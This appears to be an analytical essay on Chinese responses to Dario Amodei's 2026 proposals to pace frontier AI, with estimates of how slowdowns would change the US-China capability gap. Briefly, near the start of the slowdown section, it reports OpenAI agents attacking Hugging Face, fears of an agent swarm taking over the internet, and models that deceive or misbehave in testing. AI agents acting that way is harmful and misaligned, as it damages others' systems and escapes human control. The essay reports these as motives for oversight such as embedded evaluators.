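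The evidence so far fits the suspicion that Chinese firms make sacrifices for safety only when doing so doesn't threaten their competitive position. Z.ai gave up some time and Moonshot gave up part of one skill, but both kept everything that helps a model compete for ordinary customers. No Chinese company is known to have stopped or slowed the training of a general model for safety reasons, as OpenAI did for about two weeks with GPT-6 Astra. The government imposed the larger sacrifices on all firms, as with chatbots in 2023 and companion bots in 2026, so no firm lost ground to a domestic rival by complying. But Z.ai and Moonshot are only two cases, and another firm may have quietly held back a general capability.

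Investors add to the pressure. Zhipu and MiniMax are listed companies, and Moonshot has reportedly moved towards a listing in Hong Kong. Zhao points out that a company whose funding depends on visible growth has reason to release products faster, although it may also have to postpone training when it can't afford the computing. Schaefer said in the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that only a major security incident could change Beijing's calculation on open weights.

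## The American proposals to slow down and the Chinese objections

Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, and in the following weeks most Chinese statements about a slowdown responded to it. He asked for AI companies to improve their models more slowly and for the United States to widen its lead over China at the same time. Chinese readers found these two requests hard to reconcile.

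### What Amodei proposed in September

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. One was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that it was the main reason AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, and he feared that progress would outrun people's ability to understand and control these systems. The other was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that other companies, including Anthropic, had had similar but less severe incidents.

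Amodei thinks the pause that others proposed in 2023 made little sense. That year's models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes that if a slowdown gave researchers an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and researchers used that time well, the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall a great deal.

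Amodei's plan has three steps. First, every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Some regulators similarly place supervisors inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei says the steps don't have to happen strictly in that order.

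Amodei links the second step to the American lead over China, in an argument that Bauschard (2026) sets out in *The Race to What?*. He argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because if they slowed by more, those projects could pull ahead. He thinks a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger". In his view, Chinese developers would run the risks that American companies were trying to prevent, and even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones.

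He therefore wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He also wanted action against unauthorised distillation and the theft of model weights. He predicted that these measures, if executed well, would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", a passage Chinese newspapers soon quoted. He thinks AI will matter most in geopolitics during those years.

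Anthropic sees the two halves of the essay as consistent, because chip controls lengthen the American lead and a longer lead gives American companies more time to spend on safety. To Beijing, the same reasoning means that the extra time for American safety work comes from China falling further behind.

### What Altman and Musk endorsed, and what Amodei added in November

Sam Altman replied on the day the essay appeared. He agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, and promised that the company would also admit embedded evaluators. His post, reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), mentions neither China nor chips. He has separately said he worries about people losing control of AI and about one person or company gaining too much power (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Neither man endorsed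 the whole plan (Outlook India, *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*). Chinese commentators who treated the three as allies in a campaign against China had little evidence that Altman shared Amodei's views on export controls.

On 30 November, Amodei proposed an outline for American legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five principles:

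- Companies must assess the risks of their models.
- Their models must undergo testing and auditing.
- Companies must admit embedded evaluators.
- Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- The law must pace the frontier as a whole.

He again called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

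Elsewhere in the essay, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, Amodei says American states should remain free to pass stricter laws and companies should stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they comply with the new rules. He also supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which are meant to restrain China.

Amodei still linked safety to the contest with China. He praised the planned incident alert channel but summarised his third step as coordinating with China "while also holding the line on export controls". China would therefore have to accept limits on its AI development while the American limits on its chips stayed in place.

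### The official reply was milder than the headlines

Guo Jiakun's remark of 14 September about "fearmongering" became the best-known Chinese response. The Chinese wording supports Poe Zhao's reading that Guo was objecting to the way Amodei framed China. According to the Chinese report by the state broadcaster CCTV, a reporter asked about American AI companies describing China's AI development as a threat to the United States, and Guo criticised people who spread "threat narratives" (*weixie xushi*) in reply. In English the remark can sound like mockery of warnings about runaway AI. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) encourages that misreading, because it opens with the remark, leaves out the question and then summarises the American calls to slow down.

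The next day a reporter asked Guo directly about those calls. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that he said no single country or enterprise could develop effective solutions on its own, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. He objected to who would decide but neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown, which leaves his government free to discuss speed later.

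The commerce ministry may not have been replying to the essay. Stan reported that the ministry had called the essay further proof of American technological hegemony. However, an Associated Press story published by Business Standard, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), connected the ministry's criticism to accusations of distillation that American agencies had made a few days earlier. The Associated Press's account is more plausible because the ministry ordinarily responds to trade accusations from other governments, not to a chief executive's personal essay.

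Xi Jinping spent that weekend in New Delhi at a summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. He proposed an "open source and inclusive AI initiative" and said China would take the lead in setting up an open-source AI community for the group, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026). He had presumably planned this before Amodei's essay appeared, but it still shows how far apart their priorities were, since Amodei was asking for tighter control over who could learn from the best models.

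### "A pause protects whoever is ahead"

Chinese engineers were blunter than the foreign ministry. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) collected several of their posts. Zhang Xuanming, a researcher on Alibaba's Qwen team, wrote on 11 September that a pause is manageable for people who already have resources but not for those still building their careers. He argued that a slowdown is a precaution for market leaders, but that a general pause could close the frontier to rising companies before they can compete.

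Zhang posted this the day before Amodei's essay appeared, so he wasn't responding to it. He was criticising a general pause, which Amodei rejects. His argument is strong against a pause that binds everyone, because if all companies stop at the same moment, the trailing ones can't catch up until the pause ends.

The argument is weaker against Amodei's first two steps, which would bind only companies in democratic countries. Alibaba could carry on as before while its American competitors slowed down. Trump rejected the call because he thinks slowing down would throw away the American lead. A Chinese engineer who worries that a slowdown would freeze that lead is probably thinking of a different kind of slowdown than Trump is.

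Zhang may still be right about the outcome. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that the United States could probably slow down on its own and stay ahead, because Chinese developers gain so much from following it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, reaches a similar conclusion from the American advantage in compute, which he puts at nine to one. But American companies would then stay ahead because they have more compute and because Chinese developers depend on following them, and both advantages exist whether or not anyone slows down.

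Ronny He, an engineer at the Shanghai company MiniMax, made a different complaint on 13 September. One day the mission was AGI, he wrote, and the next day the Americans were telling everyone to slow down. He asked why they always had the right to define the game and change its rules. He was objecting to who has the authority, so no calculation about the gap can answer him. Under Amodei's plan, companies in democratic countries would write the common standards, and Chinese companies would not encounter them until the governments negotiated. The state-run newspaper *China Daily* compared this to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Amodei has said the steps can happen out of order, so talks with China could come earlier. He could answer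 Ronny He's complaint better by inviting Chinese experts to help draft the standards.

### "The call is containment"

The *Global Times* developed this objection most fully in its editorial of 13 September, saying that Amodei wanted to strangle Chinese AI first and negotiate a slowdown once the gap had widened. It cited the measures on chips, distillation and the security of model weights as evidence of a "hidden agenda", according to La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a veteran commentator on telecoms and technology policy, made the same point more carefully that day. He said Amodei accepts that global pacing needs China's cooperation, yet advocates restrictions meant to slow China down and widen the American lead. His comments appeared in People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a *Global Times*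 report that the Party newspaper's website reprinted and that therefore lacks the authority of a *People's Daily* editorial.

The objection describes the essay accurately, apart from the word "hidden". Amodei writes openly that he wants to slow China and widen the US lead. He also promises that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

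It doesn't follow that safety is a pretext. Anthropic was openly asking for tighter export controls long before it asked for pacing. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Anthropic urged Washington to tighten them because Chinese companies were closing the gap through distillation. In another policy paper, Anthropic described two possible futures for 2028 and preferred the one in which democracies have a "commanding lead". Adding a call to slow down made it harder to persuade Washington to support a wider lead, and the president attacked the call within days. If Amodei had wanted only to hold China back, he would have done better not to call for pacing.

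Amodei's main answer is that democracies could not slow down at all without a lead. Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but he finds the rest of the argument incomplete. He asks which capabilities the lead is supposed to be in, how large it would have to be, and how a slightly better model would bring military domination. He also finds it inconsistent that Amodei fears AI will escape human control when he writes about safety, but assumes the same systems will obey whichever state owns them when he writes about China.

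Bauschard's most serious point is that a very large American lead might make China's leaders think they were running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report which warned that they could respond by moving against Taiwan or disrupting American AI work. That is speculative, but a milder reaction is likely. Each new chip restriction gives China more reason to distrust a proposal for joint limits, so the measures that allow more time for the second step probably make the third step harder.

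Chinese officials could still accept part of the plan and refuse the rest, because evaluators can work inside a company whether or not China is allowed to buy advanced chips. *China Daily* came close to this position. It accused the American companies of trying to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic, but still called for the two countries to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone".

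The anger over restrictions also predates Amodei's essay. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his article on the dangers of AI on 12 September, the same day as the essay, so he could hardly have been replying to it. He complained that "certain countries" used national security as a reason to blacklist companies and withhold advanced technology, according to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. He was describing American policy as he already saw it, and Amodei's requests about chips fit that description.

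### "The call is good business"

The objection that AI companies call for a slowdown out of commercial self-interest depends less on geopolitics, and many Americans make it too. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) gave the longest Chinese version on 18 September. Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing that might raise $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion, and Amodei's essay came out the day after those plans became public. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, said the companies wanted to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers. He also thought that talk of a slowdown could make weaker revenue growth look like responsible leadership.

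Other Chinese experts suggested different ways Anthropic could profit. Liu Shaoshan, a roboticist in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that describing AI as decisive for national security turns an ordinary company into "strategic infrastructure" and raises its value. Xiao Qian, vice dean of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, pointed to competition from cheap Chinese open models. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, more than American models, according to a report from spring 2026.

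In the United States, the former White House official David Sacks called the proposal "a regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow down. Anthropic has boasted of a possible market worth $30 trillion. Karpf is willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he doubts that the industry should police itself.

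These facts show that Anthropic had a motive, but they don't show that Amodei disbelieves what he wrote. He was working on AI risk by 2016, years before Anthropic existed. The November essay also doesn't fit well with an attempt at regulatory capture. A company seeking that would normally want one lenient federal law that overrides state laws and shields anyone who complies with it from lawsuits, and Amodei opposes both the override and the shield. He also writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, which is close to Karpf's view.

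Liu Dian of Fudan University has a better argument, because it holds even if Amodei is sincere. Established companies can afford testing, audits and compliance, while newcomers would struggle to, so the rules could slow competitors more than leaders. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by applying the rules only above a high level of spending or capability, but that would help small companies more than Moonshot or DeepSeek, which are trying to reach the frontier and would soon come under the rules.

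ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* offers an explanation for why so many people in China attribute the American proposals to commercial motives. It argues that political analysts in Beijing tend to explain American company heads' actions by looking at balance sheets and opinion polls, and miss how strongly many of these executives believe what they say. When the ChinaTalk writer described Amodei's views on democracy and AI to a Chinese conference-goer in Seoul, the conference-goer was baffled that the reasoning was so simple and asked whether there was nothing else. One conversation proves little about a country, but it fits the published replies, several of which look for a commercial explanation without discussing whether Amodei might be right about the danger.

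### "Catching up comes first"

Xu Zhijun, the rotating chairman of Huawei, gave the most conciliatory refusal. In remarks reported by the Chinese technology site Kuai Keji on 8 October, he said people in China probably feel the potential risks of AI much less strongly than people in the American industry. He said the first priority for Chinese model companies was to catch up, and that once their technology was advanced enough, they would be able to sense the risks themselves and would naturally reach the same judgement as the American leaders. He also said the industry had to balance development against risk. According to the headline, Huawei said Chinese models are weaker and therefore need to speed up, but in the text Xu was talking about how people perceive the danger.

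Xu's argument resembles Amodei's view in 2023 that slowing down makes little sense while models are too weak to show what can go wrong. The two men disagree about whether Chinese models have passed that point. By Amodei's criteria they have, as shown by Kimi K3's behaviour in testing and GLM-5.3's hacking skills. The danger of these models depends on what they can do, even if a stronger model exists in California. Chinese specialists also don't have to wait for an accident of their own, since they included the American incidents in Framework 3.0 as warnings.

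The Chinese replies also disagree about how far behind China is. A Global Times article of 16 September cited the Stanford AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, to argue that American companies were calling for a slowdown out of anxiety. Xu's reason for waiting is that China is too far behind to feel the danger. If the gap really is that small, Chinese models carry nearly the same risks as American ones and his reason no longer holds. If he is right, American companies have less to be anxious about. A commentator who makes both arguments needs to explain how they fit together. Benchmarks may understate the gap, which would support Xu, and engineers such as Lin Junyang have described it as wide.

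Chinese developers are already working towards the kind of system that Amodei fears most. According to Exame, Z.ai announced on 13 September that it had raised 33.5 billion yuan, about $5 billion. It planned to spend 60% of the money on its next model and on a "fully self-trainable" system. The week before, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and colleagues, including engineers from ByteDance, submitted a paper that laid out a five-stage path to systems that can improve their own code. In March, Zhou had urged a standards group to anticipate frontier risks. Neither project shows that China is close to full recursive self-improvement, but if developers feel the risks only after they have caught up, such a system may already be running by then.

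Xu also has a commercial interest, since Huawei sells the chips that Chinese companies would use to catch up. Like Anthropic's listing, this interest does not refute the argument. Xu expects Chinese companies to agree with the Americans eventually, so American negotiators could ask him what evidence would show that they had reached that point, and whether China would accept limits then. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that advisers at the Hong Kong forum on 2 December still put development first.

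### "No American company will really slow down"

Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the *Global Times* on 16 September that no company would slow down. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said. On 13 September, Lin Junyang, who had already left his job leading the Qwen models, was exasperated that Americans were telling him to slow down just as his side was trying to speed up. He told American executives to stop pretending that they needed permission, probably meaning that they could slow down on their own if they wanted to.

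The *Global Times* investigation supports Ma with a list of Anthropic's computing contracts. They include $35 billion with Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale, about $1.25 billion a month with Musk's SpaceX, and more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon. The *Global Times* also cites the *Wall Street Journal*'s observation that Anthropic had not paused or slowed its own work. It notes that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, days before Altman endorsed pacing.

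The contracts are weaker evidence than they look, because a company needs compute to serve customers and do safety research as well as to train stronger models. Amodei also never proposed to stop training, so both the contracts and the release of GPT-6 Astra are consistent with pacing. OpenAI had paused that model's training before releasing it, so Ma's flat statement was already wrong when he made it.

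Anthropic's own claims are harder to assess. Amodei wrote in November that the company had "at many points" given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He also said that embedded evaluators had started work and that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following all five of his principles voluntarily. If these claims are true, Anthropic has made sacrifices that would be unexpected if the containment and self-interest objections were right. But to check this, an outsider would have to know how fast Anthropic would otherwise have moved, which only Anthropic could estimate. Mowshowitz, who is sympathetic to pacing, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

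Embedded evaluators were supposed to settle such doubts, and Amodei calls them the key to verifying any promise about pace. Mowshowitz reports that the evaluators are not getting the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. If a friendly American observer cannot confirm that the companies have slowed down, a sceptic in Beijing has no reason to assume it. Ma's objection is therefore stronger as a complaint about missing proof than as a prediction. It is also the Chinese objection that American companies could most easily address, by giving the evaluators the promised access and letting them publish what they find about the pace of work.

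### Chinese voices closer to a slowdown

No Chinese official, company head or well-known scientist appears to have publicly welcomed Amodei's proposal in September or October. The nearest thing to sympathy was a personal blog post of 13 September, translated in part by ChinaTalk, by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes kernels, the low-level code that makes AI run fast on chips. Liu expected AI to write kernels as well as he does within six months or a year, and he grieved over losing a skill he had spent years perfecting. But he wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too", because other companies' models would end his career even if he held back.

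Many American researchers justify their work in the same way. The usual remedy is a rule that binds everyone at once, but Liu did not ask for one. He would rather have the strongest AI supplied to everyone openly and cheaply, and he especially didn't want Anthropic to control it, which he compared to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. A slowdown that left Anthropic in front would give him the outcome he fears most, so his regret about the race doesn't mean he supports Amodei's plan. His regret was also about work and inequality, and had little to do with losing control of AI.

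Readers on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported Liu's post, and some dismissed Amodei's warnings as tired alarmism. The state-owned business outlet Yicai covered it sympathetically. The post was still online on 18 September, although Liu had cut short a passage about communism because he worried that censors would block it. The censors evidently tolerated an engineer who regretted the race and blamed Anthropic, but they might have treated him differently if he had asked DeepSeek to slow down.

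## How different kinds of slowdown would change the gap

The Alibaba researcher Zhang Xuanming fears that a pause would protect whoever is ahead, while Donald Trump fears that a slowdown would make the United States lose its lead. Each is right about some kinds of slowdown, and rough arithmetic can show which. The results depend on how large the gap is and why it persists, and experts disagree about both.

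### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates of the gap measure how much earlier an American model first performed as well as the best Chinese model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this with an index that combines many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. On this index, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

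On 3 December 2026, Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about three months. His method, which HeadTopics summarised in Japanese, uses one fixed version of an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so that later changes to the tests can't distort the comparison. He notes the day a developer published a model's weights and looks for the first public closed model that scored at least as well. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed, because a gap measured this way grows daily until the follower releases a better model.

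The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Epoch's seven months is an average that goes back to 2023. For open-weight models since January 2026, Epoch AI puts the lag at four months. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open models, estimated 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported. Measured by release dates, the gap probably narrowed in the first half of 2026.

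The choice of test affects the measured gap as much as the choice of period. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers can train towards a public test, sometimes without meaning to, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Cybersecurity tests also give longer lags. Chris McGuire said in a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) that a joint American and British government assessment put Kimi K3 about six months behind in cybersecurity.

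Stanford's figure of 2.7%, which the *Global Times* used to argue that American companies were anxious, is much harder to interpret. Stanford's AI Index said in April 2026 that the performance gap had "effectively closed", MeriTalk reported. The 2.7% comes from Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers, and the difference there was 17% in 2023, according to War on the Rocks. Arena ratings work much like chess ratings, so a 2.7% difference doesn't directly show how many months apart two models are or how many tasks each can do. Voters also find it hard to tell strong models apart. They preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), although the smaller model does quite a bit worse on some benchmarks. On a broader index from Artificial Analysis, the best American model scored 65 in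 late November 2026 and the best Chinese one scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

All these comparisons leave out models that American companies have finished but not released. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models inside the company for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. To account for this, ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch's seven-month estimate. The two months are one writer's personal estimate, but the gap is surely larger than comparisons of released models suggest.

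*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, separates the backward-looking gap, which all the figures above measure, from the forward-looking gap, which is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The forward-looking gap is a forecast and depends on the resources each side has. Lin Junyang, Tang Jie and Yao Shunyu were talking about this gap when they sounded gloomy about China's chances in January 2026. Lin gave long odds on a Chinese company leapfrogging the Americans, and he pointed to the massive amount of compute that OpenAI puts into next-generation research, according to Bloomberg. Tang warned that excitement over new open models could hide a widening gap.

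Yao, who had recently left OpenAI for Tencent, was more hopeful about China catching up than about it leading. He said Chinese teams are confident that they can reproduce a method within months once somebody has shown that it works. In ChinaTalk's translation, he doubts that China has enough people willing to bet on unproven ideas, and he wonders whether it can build its own lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. The gap narrowed in 2026, but that doesn't contradict any of the three men, because a country can get faster at copying without getting closer to reaching something new first.

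Graham Webster of Stanford University rejects any single figure for the gap. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, he points out that a capable model which people can run on their own machines does some jobs that no closed American model can do. That is a good reason not to treat the gap as a measure of the whole competition. The calculations below require one number, though, so they use seven months, which is Epoch's long-run average and close to the cybersecurity estimates.

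### What keeps the gap open, and what narrows it

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has produced the estimate that matters most for a slowdown. According to ChinaTalk's description of it, the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. Using evidence such as experiments with DeepSeek's R1 model, IFP estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 months of this lead through distillation. That leaves a gap of about 6.5 months, close to the one Epoch observes.

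If 16 times as much compute is worth 13 months of lead, each of the four doublings is worth about 3.25 months. American companies that gave up half their compute would therefore lose about 3.25 months of lead. The loss is modest because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* provides a consistency check. It says distillation helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would, which is two doublings, or 6.5 months at the same rate.

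The figure of 3.25 months per doubling of compute is not very solid. An IFP report from August 2026 used different numbers. It put the American advantage in compute at about ten times and the lead at about eight months, and said that countering distillation could add about seven more. Ten times is about 3.3 doublings. If those doublings produced an eight-month lead, each is worth 2.4 months. If they produced a 15-month lead that distillation has cut to eight, each is worth 4.5. The seven months also came from an American industry estimate, and American companies have a reason to overstate the effects of distillation because they want the government to act against it.

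The ratio of compute is also uncertain, even among insiders. Lin's range is ten to a hundred times. In October 2025, the US Federal Reserve found that the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, according to Just Security. That ratio of about five would be worth less than eight months of lead at 3.25 months per doubling. But it compares whole countries, whereas the figure of 16 compares leading companies, and American compute has grown quickly since then.

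Some critics think compute matters less than IFP assumes. When Moonshot, with about 300 employees, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind said Western policy and investment rested on the single assumption that computing power determines capability. She thinks "a small lab with taste" can greatly reduce the compute it needs. Michiel Bakker of MIT and Google DeepMind thought distillation alone could not explain the model's results. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes both.

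Their point is fair, but IFP's argument doesn't depend on distillation explaining everything. Its estimate attributes half of a 13-month lead to distillation, and the rest of what Chinese models can do to Chinese engineers. Kimi K3 was also less of a departure from earlier Chinese models than it first seemed. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz observes that its preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, and that the model's unusually large size explains many of its gains.

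Ho gives further reasons to doubt that clever Chinese engineering can make up for a large shortage of compute. Testing new ideas takes compute, so companies with more compute can test more of them. They can also copy Chinese innovations, which Chinese developers often publish. Even a company that understood an American breakthrough on the day it came out might need three months to train a model that used it, while the leader moved on, so a follower that only copies ideas will usually stay some distance behind.

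### How much fast following is worth

The best evidence that distillation works comes from small experiments. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples produced by its own strongest model, and the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The small model learned from finished reasoning that the stronger model had acquired through expensive trial and error.

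How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the subject. When researchers distilled R1 into models from Alibaba's Qwen family, the resulting models scored as well on a test of scientific questions as models that had used several times more compute. On a mathematics test, they matched models that had used at least hundreds of times more. Ho thinks the mathematics result is misleading because a developer needs a model that is good at many things. He guesses that, across a broad range of abilities, distillation is worth a several-fold increase in compute but probably not a tenfold one. The fourfold figure that 80,000 Hours gives is within his range.

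Nobody has directly measured how much distillation has helped China as a whole. SCSP, a Washington think tank that works on technology competition, tracks the gap between the two countries on Epoch's index in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had widened again to about 9 by November 2025. SCSP warns that such data cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of China's own progress. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that distillation improves models only to a limited extent. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models, reviewed the campaigns Anthropic had described in his Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* and judged their real impact "very mixed".

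ChinaTalk argues that 6.5 months is too low for fast following as a whole, because a follower saves money in other ways. It compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to avoid the wind. American companies pay high prices for the newest training datasets and for the practice environments used in reinforcement learning. Some months later, sellers offer the same products for much less. A company that waits and pays a tenth of the price can spend the difference on something else. Followers also gain from published research, gossip and theft.

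The evidence is thin, but most of it suggests that the gap would widen without distillation. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates a smaller current gap, of three to six months, and also thinks it could almost double without distillation. Chinese developers would still be good without American models to learn from, but they would be noticeably further behind. This makes it hard to work out how a slowdown would change the gap, because slowing American developers would also slow some of the progress that Chinese developers depend on.

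### A seven-month gap under six kinds of slowdown

The table below applies these estimates to different slowdowns as an illustration, not a forecast. One month of progress means what American developers now achieve in a month. Ranges reflect different assumptions about how much Chinese developers rely on American models.

| Slowdown | What happens to a seven-month gap | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
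| Both countries halve their speed | Grows to 14 months | The leader |
| Both pause for six months | Grows to 13 months, later returns to seven | The leader, for a time |
| Both stop at today's American level | Closes after seven to 13 months | The follower |
| Only the United States halves its compute | Shrinks to about four or five months | The follower |
| American companies delay releases by six months | Seven to 13 months, counting unreleased models | Mostly the leader |
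| Both halve their speed and chip controls halve Chinese compute | Grows to about 20 months | The leader |

When both countries slow to half speed, the difference between their models stays the same, but Chinese developers take longer to cover it. They are seven months of progress behind today's American level, and at half speed that progress takes 14 months. Zhang's objection holds here, because his company would wait twice as long for a model its American competitors already have and would get no closer to them.

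A pause has the same effect for a shorter time. If everyone stopped training for six months, Chinese companies would still need seven months after the pause to reach the level at which the Americans had stopped, so they would get there 13 months after the Americans did. Beyond that level, the gap would return to seven months, because both sides lost the same six months. A pause would therefore do lasting harm to the trailing companies only if something else happened during it, such as investors giving up on them or the leaders signing up customers who won't switch.

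A fixed ceiling has the opposite effect. If neither country may go beyond today's best American models, American companies must stop at once, while Chinese companies can continue until they catch up. This would take about seven months if they kept advancing at their current pace, and about 13 if they lost the benefits of fast following. The second figure is probably too high, because Chinese companies could still learn from the American models at the ceiling. A higher ceiling would delay China's catching up but not prevent it. Americans therefore have more reason than Chinese to object to this kind of slowdown. But the US would still have far more compute, so it could run many more copies of equally capable models for its companies or armed forces.

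If only American companies halved their compute, subtracting the progress they would lose shrinks the gap from seven months to 3.75. This overstates the loss, because a smaller lead gives Chinese developers less to copy. If copying always recovers about half of the lead that the difference in compute would give the Americans, the gap shrinks only to a little over five months. The AI Futures Project's version of a slowdown is much deeper, leaving 5% of a company's compute for making models more capable. For a company that now uses half its compute that way, this would be a tenfold cut and a delay of nearly 11 months, which is more than the observed lead. Even then, on IFP's ratio, American developers would have 1.6 times as much compute for this work as Chinese developers have now, which would give them a lead of about two months before any copying. That estimate is unreliable, because two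 months is well within the error of every number used here.

### Delayed releases

The effect of delaying the release of finished models would depend on how much Chinese companies learn from American releases. Suppose American companies keep improving their models at full speed but release each one six months later. If Chinese companies learned nothing from American models, their progress would not change. The gap between released models would shrink from seven months to one, but the gap including unreleased models would still be seven months. If Chinese progress depended entirely on American releases, Chinese companies would fall six months further behind. The gap between released models would then stay at seven months, while the gap including unreleased models would grow to 13.

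The truth is somewhere between these extremes, so ChinaTalk expects release delays to preserve the real lead and perhaps widen it. Ho likewise says distillation is limited partly because the leaders can keep their best models to themselves. Delays work less well against stolen weights and leaked ideas, which can reach China before a release. They also cost American companies sales, although ChinaTalk doubts that all of them would go to Chinese competitors.

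Policymakers could easily misread the results of such a delay. After a few months, public leaderboards might show Chinese models almost level with American ones, and newspapers would report that the slowdown had cost the United States its lead. Only people with access to the unreleased models would know otherwise. A Chinese official might also have good reason to dislike a measure that appears to help China but widens the gap out of public view.

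### Slowing down while chip controls tighten

The last row of the table comes closest to what Chinese critics think Amodei is asking for. If new controls halved the compute available to Chinese developers, the American advantage would rise from 16 times to 32, which is one more doubling. The controls would widen the gap from seven months of progress to about ten, and a slowdown to half speed would double the time Chinese developers need to close it, to about 20 months.

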